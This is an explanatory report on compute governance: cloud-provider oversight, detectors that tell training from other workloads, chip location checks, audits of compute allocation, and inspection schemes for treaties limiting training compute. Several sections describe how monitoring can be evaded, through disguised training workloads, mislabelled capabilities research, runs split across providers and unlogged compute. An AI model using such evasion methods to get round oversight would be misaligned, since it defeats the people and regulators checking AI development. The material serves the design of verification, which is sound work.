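When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has its own record of how many the developer used and for how long. A regulator could compare that record with the training compute the developer reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes using providers for oversight, much as governments use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would verify the identities of their largest customers, record what they rent, compare those records with the customers' own reports, and cut off customers who break the rules.

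### What a cloud provider can see

Providers already collect most of this information to send bills and keep their machines running. The following table is adapted from Heim and colleagues, who drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews.

| Information | Does the provider already have it? | What it shows | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Give false details |
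| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Very difficult |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | Change how the work runs, probably making it slower |
| How busy each chip's arithmetic units and memory are | Some providers do | The type of work and the compute used | Change how the work runs, probably making it slower |
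| Code, data and training settings | No | Exactly what the customer ran | Not applicable |

The hours and hardware a customer is billed for set an upper limit on the customer's compute. Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 60 days, or 11.5 million GPU-hours. In that time the chips could perform 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their 16-bit peak, or 8.2 × 10²⁵ at their 8-bit peak. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer did not train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on this cluster. It can't rule out a run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because 40% utilisation of the 16-bit peak would give 1.6 × 10²⁵. A provider that measures how busy each chip was can estimate the compute more closely.

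Heim and colleagues suggest that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the H100's peak 16-bit throughput, the hardware formula gives about 38,000 chips for the same duration and utilisation. A provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss some who could pass the threshold.

The upper limit covers everything the customer ran, so Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what they are doing. The provider can then check whether the declaration fits the records.

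A customer can also divide a run among providers. If five providers each supply 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.25 × 10²⁶, but each provider sees only a fifth of it. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total compute. A provider could then notice a customer who trains for a few weeks on one very large cluster and continues on another company's. Providers or a regulator would have to combine records from several companies to detect a customer who uses several small clusters at once.

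### Telling training from other work

Large training runs keep thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, send data between machines in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. Inference varies more because it depends on when users send requests. Researchers have trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to use these signals to tell training and inference apart.

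Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They warn that the researchers who tested these classifiers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on only a few hardware configurations. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In a later experiment, Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) covered more hardware and tested deliberate attempts to disguise training. They ran 162 workloads on nine Nvidia GPU models, for a total of 1,404 runs. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 3%.

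That rate could still cause many false accusations, because training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs but would probably be a much smaller share of a cloud provider's jobs. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are training, a classifier with the same error rates would flag all or nearly all of those 20, plus about 30 others. Most of the flags would be wrong, so the provider would need to investigate the flagged jobs before reporting anyone.

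Rahman and Tajdari then tried to evade their own classifier over five rounds. Their methods included slowing the chips, mixing training with inference, and imitating cryptocurrency mining. The hardest disguises to detect came from an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings. When the classifier had not seen such disguises before, it was right only 43 to 87% of the time. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, which is encouraging because large runs need many. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, while a leading developer uses tens of thousands.

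The readings also have to be genuine. A customer renting machines normally can't alter what the provider's system records, but a company that owns its data centre could report false numbers. An inspector who doesn't trust the owner can instead measure electricity from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of models it had not been trained on. Their four methods of disguising the workload slowed training by 28 to 69%. Measuring current this way requires physical access to the hardware, and they tested only one chip.

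A meter on the whole building would be much easier to install. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute recording. A day contains 288 recordings, so a site that never trained anything would still set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's recordings cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run, and the detector still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise found. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same training result.

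However, all the power data was simulated, so nobody knows how well the detector would work in a real data centre. Other workloads with a regular cycle can also trigger it.

These methods also can't classify compute the way the EU's rules do. Under the European Commission's guidelines, generating reinforcement-learning attempts or synthetic data can count as training compute, but the chips are running inference during this work, so a classifier might label it as serving customers. The main kinds of training in the two hardware experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

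### The American reporting rules

Since 2021, the US has tried to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which addressed malicious cyber activity rather than AI, directed the Commerce Department to propose the rules. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reports on AI training.

Commerce published its proposal in January 2024. Under the text reproduced by Justia (2024), US providers would have to run a "know-your-customer" programme covering foreigners who open or keep an account. Providers would also have to tell the government when foreigners used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A summary on JD Supra adds that providers could work with foreign resellers only if the resellers ran an equivalent programme. The comment period ended in April 2024, according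 to BIS, the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with large training runs or with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. About 101,000 H100s would reach that speed at their 16-bit peak, or half as many at their 8-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Cluster reports would show who could train a very large model, and satellite images could help to check the reports.

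President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the quarterly reports, in January 2025. Commerce could still finish the customer-identification rule, because that rule also rests on the 2021 order. An archived copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, collected in March 2025, lists it as proposed but not final, and there is no public sign that Commerce has finalised either rule since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the 2023 order showed reporting by cloud providers to be feasible, but the order is weak evidence for this if neither rule took effect.

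| Measure | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule (January 2024) | Identify foreign cloud customers and report their large training runs | Proposed; no sign of a final rule |
| Quarterly reports (September 2024) | Report large training runs and clusters | Proposed; the order behind it revoked |
| Interim rule on overseas renting (November 2026) | Stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad | Issued |
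| Chip Security Act | Check where exported chips are | Not enacted; in talks on the annual defence bill |

The interim rule, which Lau and colleagues date to 16 November, shows how the focus has moved from reporting AI training to keeping chips away from China.

### Licences, buyers and resale

Export controls let the government check a buyer before a chip leaves the country. The exporter applies for a licence, and officials decide whether the buyer and the intended use are acceptable. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, officials previously refused applications to export some advanced chips to China by default, but since January 2026 they have reviewed them case by case.

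The number of chips licensed for export can differ greatly from the number delivered. Lau and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Counting the approved chips as part of China's stock would have overstated it by that amount.

A licence also can't show who will control a chip after delivery. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. The US Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of restricted buyers in November 2026, after Megaspeed had already received its chips.

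A chip registry would extend the record beyond the first sale by listing each chip's serial number, owner and location. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a location registry, but only two included customer checks by cloud providers. They think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips and their memory. Tracking existing chips is harder. Using Epoch AI's data, they could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents) to an owner. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

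Registries depend on owners reporting resales, which smugglers won't do. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected after their tips, as reported in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House still has to vote on it.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip's location can be checked from a distance because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 km per millisecond. The chip can therefore be no further away than

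distance = delay × 200 km ÷ 2

where the delay is in milliseconds and the division by two accounts for the return journey.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 8 milliseconds. If the signals travelled by fibre, the chip is at most 800 km away. Even if part of the route used radio, which travels at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be 1,200 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply by fibre.

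A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because busy networks and indirect routes add delay. A chip in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to answer, which is also consistent with southern China. Repeating the test and using the fastest reply helps, as does using servers in several cities. The method is weakest near borders. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border.

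The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise a computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a chip in China. A chip that is offline can't reply, so someone would have to inspect it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind a condition of exporting advanced chips. The bill was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Chip makers would also have to report credible information that their products had reached forbidden buyers, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

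Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options under the bill: inspections, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips. Commerce would choose among them, so the bill would not require the use of signal delays. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If it accepted companies' statements alone, the law would add little to the present system.

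Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections and not random ones. Her objection is sound, because a company that knows the date in advance may be able to bring back chips it has sold. If 500 of a company's 10,000 chips are still missing when an inspector arrives, asking to see 60 serial numbers chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

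The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, replied that Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Measuring the delay is simple, so the doubt is mainly about securing the keys and running the system across many countries.

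Nvidia has software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The company has not publicly confirmed that the technology needed for the bill exists. But in November it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, Lau and colleagues report.

Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December 2026, but negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

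### Coverage, cost and privacy

Cloud records are most useful for monitoring developers that rent compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta own much of their computing capacity, so they would be keeping records on themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute, but a regulator would then need another way to check the records. Records of rented compute may not be independent either, since cloud companies often have partnerships with the developers they serve.

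Foreign clouds are another gap. The January 2024 proposal would not have covered foreign subsidiaries of US providers, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. A customer could avoid the checks by renting from one of them or from a foreign company. Heim and colleagues say this is why their scheme would need support from many countries. Chip makers can set conditions for some foreign clouds sooner, because a cloud company that wants more Nvidia chips has a reason to accept Nvidia's terms.

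Opponents argue that such conditions will drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

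The Huawei figures are better evidence against banning sales to China than against location checks, which would not block permitted sales. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* likewise treats Huawei's protected home market as the best argument against keeping Nvidia out of China. The satellite example is more relevant to buyers in other countries, who may dislike hardware that reports its location to an American company. How many would switch depends on whether they can buy comparable chips elsewhere.

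Privacy is a stronger objection to identity checks than to location checks. The location of a data-centre chip reveals little about any person, while a customer-identification programme collects names, addresses and payment details that a government may later demand. Heim and colleagues respond that only the few customers renting enough chips to train a frontier model need close scrutiny. The January 2024 proposal was much broader and covered foreign account holders whether or not they trained AI. A minimum rental size would remove most of the burden on small customers and the providers that check them.

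Customers also have trade secrets to protect. Readings taken once a second contain no code or data, but more detailed measurements can reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters and to reconstruct users' text. A regulator that installed fast power probes to detect training would therefore have to protect the recordings almost as carefully as the models.

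## Auditing how a developer uses its compute

A cloud provider's records show how many chips a developer rented and for how long, but not which research the developer used them for. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He wants the disclosures as a first step toward "pacing", which means delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability. Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a detailed procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November, a week after Lifland's post.

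### What a count of training runs misses

A count of final training runs leaves out the experiments and other work that took most of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. It also leaves out the compute that developers use to run their own models internally. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

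Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how this affects forecasts. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

speed of progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Doubling compute alone makes progress 1.37 times as fast, and doubling labour alone makes it 1.46 times as fast. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Audited figures for Anthropic's research compute over the past year would show whether the company made such an increase.

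A regulator who wants to slow AI development would need to know how much of a company's compute goes to capability research, as well as to safety research, because a company can double its safety share without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, extra safety compute delays new capabilities if it comes from capability research but not if it comes from customers. Taking it from customers still cuts the chance of a catastrophe in Gan's baseline, from an assumed 75% to 51%.

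### From workload logs to a published split

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company first logs every job, or workload, that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the GPU-hours used, the type of chip and the time, along with other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who started it | What it processed | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
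| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Internal key | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and transcript | The workloads it monitors |

The links would let an auditor see which experiments an internal agent launched. Some entries would lack a transcript because companies promise not to keep certain customers' data.

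The company then converts the GPU-hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. Suppose it owns 100,000 H100s and 80,000 newer chips that are 2.5 times as fast, and uses all the newer ones for research. Research takes 44% of the chip-hours but 67% of the H100-equivalent hours. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads by purpose. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability also counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are borderline. They think the exact definition matters little, provided that a company can't use compute from the other categories to make its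 models much more capable.

The company also estimates its idle compute, which consists of spare chips, chips that are down and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a hypothetical split.

| Category | Share of compute in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
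| Serving customers, all other use | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts toward capabilities, so the capabilities total is 66%. Dean and Larsen also describe a hypothetical company that has slowed down, where capabilities work takes 20% of compute and customers get 51%.

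The company would publish a split like this every two weeks or so, together with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects picked at random from the non-capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If they used 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from its description.

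### How one label changes the shares

A hypothetical company with 300,000 H100-equivalents has about 100 million H100-equivalent hours available in two weeks. It uses 12 million of them to train a model to find errors in code written by other models. The company might call this safety work because the model can catch sabotage. But the model can also score code during reinforcement learning, which helps train models that are better at programming.

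| Category (invented figures) | Share if the error-finding model is safety work | Share if it is capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 40% | 52% |
| Safety research | 17% | 5% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 33% |
| Idle | 10% | 10% |

The chips do the same work in both columns, but only the second would break a rule that limited capabilities research to half of all compute. If the company left idle chips out of the total, its capabilities share would rise to 44% in the first column and 58% in the second.

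Anthropic has published a figure of this type. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026) reports that safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, took 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. For research by AI agents, the share was 12%. Soni reports that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter because it also classes work as capability work if it mainly helps safety but has some effect on capability. Anthropic's 6% would probably be lower under that rule.

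One week may also be unrepresentative, especially if a large training run starts or ends around then. A low share for safety research doesn't prove that the developer neglects it. Anthropic pointed out, according to Infobae, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that companies would find hard to exploit. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, and they accept errors about activities that use very little compute. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a company does as capabilities work, because a company that cuts back on capabilities should be able to use the freed compute for safety research and for serving customers. They suggest dropping the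 exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if auditors find the definition too hard to apply.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, avoids part of the problem by requiring publication. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all of the safety research's code and results. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety would then pay for the compute and share the benefits with every competitor. But researchers might avoid using the company's best code in their experiments because it would leak, which could make the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% for safety research.

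### What carries over from financial auditing

When Anthropic announced its metrics, it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. This claim is more plausible for the amount than for the allocation, because an auditor can count chips but has to judge what an experiment was for.

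According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the company used the compute in its logs as it claims, and that it didn't use any other compute. Financial auditors do similar work when they compare entries in the accounts with invoices and look for debts or bank accounts that the company has left out.

Their method for finding omissions also works well for compute. The invented company's 300,000 H100-equivalents have 100.8 million hours available in two weeks. If its logs cover 90 million and the auditor can confirm only 6 million idle hours, 4.8 million are unexplained, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s running for the full two weeks. The auditor could count the machines and compare the logs with purchase records, electricity use and cloud bills. A cloud bill, like a letter from a company's bank, is useful because it comes from someone outside the company. There may be no such outside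 record of how the company uses chips it owns.

Sampling and legal liability also carry over. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They expect directors who face such penalties to have the figures checked internally. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, and a listed company must publish regular financial reports.

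Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules that define, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. No agreed equivalent exists for compute, and proposals by Casper and colleagues and by others conflict even on which compute counts toward a single model's total.

There is no settled standard for the auditors either. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) lists accreditation, conflicts of interest, dependence on a few firms and liability for mistakes as open questions. The consultancy helped build an oversight system for the AI company G42 and acknowledges its interest in such work. A company that chooses and pays its own compute auditor would create the same conflict of interest that financial regulators have long had to manage.

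### The 6% claim

Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic procedure strong enough to enforce a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have good reason to get around it. The company might leave compute out of the logs, mislabel capabilities work, or have work done on others' compute.

An auditor inside one company can't see work done on compute outside it, which leaves a large gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers, including the AI laboratories within Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in each report that they did no capabilities work on outside compute, so that doing such work would make the report false.

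They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. No law yet limits a company's research compute, so nobody can compare this estimate with the error in real use.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the limit. Suppose the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, and all of it is hidden capabilities research. A company that reports cutting capabilities work from 66% to 20% would really be using 26%. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, the reported cut would slow progress to 58% of its earlier speed and the real cut would slow it to 66%, so the regulator would still get most of the slowdown.

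The error matters more under the AI Futures Project's minimums, which leave only 5% of compute for capabilities work. Hiding another 6% would more than double the compute for that work, raising the pace of progress from 31% to 45% of its earlier speed. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because AI agents do part of the labour and need compute themselves.

### Whether nearly every plan to slow AI needs disclosures

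Lifland claims, with medium confidence, that these disclosures are crucial to nearly all pacing proposals "less extreme than shutting off the GPUs". His main argument is that a company could break almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Even a rule that only requires safeguards depends on knowing that no chips run without them.

He adds that if a regulator delayed only large training runs, better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. When the regulator approved a run, the company could use them all at once and progress would jump. Other countries could also steal the algorithms. Slowing the research itself avoids this but requires checking experiments, which are smaller than training runs and harder to recognise.

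The proposals differ in how much of the disclosure they would use.

| Proposal | What someone has to check | Need to sort research by purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities research | The share of compute it takes | Yes |
| Minimum share for customers | That the work really serves customers and the company doesn't train on it | No |
| Waiting period before a new model can assist research | Which model each internal job uses, and whether the job is research | Only if safety work is exempt |
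| Approval of large training runs | That no unapproved run takes place on any chips | No |
| Limit on a company's total risk | Models, safeguards and the use of AI in research | Partly |
| Moratorium on new data centres | Construction sites | No |
| Tax on tokens | Tokens sold | No |

Some proposals for pacing AI, such as a moratorium or a token tax, need no record of how a company divides its compute. But few advocates of pacing favour them. The forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* rejects both as unattractive on their own and recommends a hard cap on research and development compute, which would require companies to disclose that division in full.

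Lifland is right that most of the other rows require someone to account for all of a company's chips, but this is less than the full proposal requires. To enforce a waiting period with no exemptions, an auditor has to know which model ran and whether it was doing research, but doesn't have to decide whether an experiment was mainly about safety. The accounting may not always need an auditor either. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that if the penalties were harsh, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify a minimum share of compute for customers.

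Common Dreams reports that Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November includes risk assessments, evaluators inside companies, and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. It does not list disclosures of how companies allocate compute among the measures. If Lifland is right, the waiting period would be hard to enforce without a log of all internal inference, which evaluators with "employee-like access" could request.

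Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the downsides, but they still want companies to disclose more to the government and the public about how they automate research. If slowing down became necessary, they would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. That would require classifying research more finely than just separating capabilities work from everything else.

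### What companies have agreed to

Anthropic has come closest to piloting this kind of audit. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes compute allocation as one of three metrics, alongside AI's share of research work and the oversight of AI agents. The company says it will publish the measures regularly. It also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor metrics such as these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The plan would give outsiders access to the records an audit needs, though it falls short of an audit that follows agreed rules.

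Anthropic is less willing to publish the details. After METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the report's heavy redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A broad split like Dean and Larsen's reveals much less. Descriptions of randomly chosen projects might raise the same objection, although they would cover only projects outside the capabilities category.

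In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments, which concern alignment, monitoring and the analysis of training runs but not compute allocation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

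Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A compute auditor would also find some information hard to establish independently. The auditor can tell from the logs how many GPU-hours an experiment took, but may have to ask the researcher who ran it what it was for.

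## Verifying compute limits between rival states

An auditor can read a company's logs and question its researchers, but a rival government can't expect that kind of access. If the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, each would want proof that the other had kept to the limit. Each would also want to prove its own compliance without revealing its models, training methods or military work.

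According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm that a state trained its declared models as it claims, that its known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips large enough for a violation. Even if checks on declared work succeed completely, they can miss a run at an undeclared site.

### Declared chips and inspections

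Verification would start with a registry of each state's AI chips, and inspectors would visit a sample of sites to check that the chips were there. New chips could be registered at the factory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes tracking each chip through packaging to its final owner, who would report any resale or loss. He counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

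An inventory shows only a state's total capacity, which can be far above the limit for a single run. At their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than 300 times the limit in the example. The inventory alone could rule out a forbidden run that year only if the state owned fewer than about 320 H100s.

### Matching saved weights to a training record

Shavit designed a way for inspectors to find out what the declared chips have been used for. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory during training, so each chip holds some of the model's weights (parameters). At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the weights in memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the data. Changing the data even slightly changes the hash, so the owner can't later substitute other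 weights without being detected. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash.

For every training run, the owner also keeps a record containing the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. When inspectors choose a chip, they check its serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The owner must then produce the weights that match each hash and the record of the training run that produced them.

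The inspectors need to check this record without reading it. Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The owner loads the record there, and the cluster reruns a few short stretches of the training. If each rerun produces a model close to the next saved copy, the record is probably genuine. The cluster can then calculate the run's total compute from the record and report only whether it was within the limit. The same check would work for rules about training data or test scores.

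The least developed part of the scheme is proving that a record is genuine. Rerunning a stretch of training doesn't give exactly the same weights, because the hardware introduces small variations, so the test has to tolerate some difference. Shavit left finding an efficient and provably secure test to future work. If an owner committed to its training data before a run began, a false record would be much harder to construct. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because the model generates much of the data as it trains.

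Inspectors would also need a reliable way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, Shavit would exempt some chips from the special firmware, and the proof would cover only the chips that a state allows others to monitor. This is a serious limitation for a treaty, since a state would probably want to exempt the chips it uses for military work.

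### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can check only a sample of chips, because finding weights from a forbidden run on a single chip is enough to expose the run. However, weights saved before the run passed the limit don't show a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run at least twice as large as the limit, and counts only the weights saved in its second half.

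The share of a state's chips that hold evidence is

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e⁻ᶠᵀ)

where H is the limit in FLOP, a is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, T is the length of the second half in days, C is the number of chips the state owns, and f is the average number of copies a chip saves per day. If inspectors choose n chips at random, the chance that at least one of them holds evidence is

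1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Shavit rounds the H100's speed to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumes that the chips run at full speed. On those assumptions, a state with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 3,858 chips, or 3.9% of its stock, to do the second 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If a chip saves its weights every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one copy in that time, so about 3.7% of all the state's chips would hold evidence.

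| Chips inspected | Chance of finding the run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 85% |
| 62 | 90% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 124 | 99% |

The first 62 inspections give a 90% chance of finding the training run, and the next 62 add only nine percentage points. These figures cautiously assume that the chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the same run would need 9,645 chips, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding it after checking only 24. Training more slowly on fewer chips would hardly help a violator, because the run would last through more rounds of inspection.

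The number of inspections depends on total computing capacity, regardless of how many owners share it. For the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a 90% chance of finding the same run would take about 12,600 inspections a month, or 153,000 a year. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 150 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. These figures assume that every chip is in the inventory and that inspectors can trust the saved hashes and training records.

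### Counting operations on the chip

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose pairing each AI chip with a second processor that monitors its work. An enclosure around both would show whether anyone had tampered with them. Among other things, the second processor could count the chip's operations. But chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a simple running total would count the same work repeatedly.

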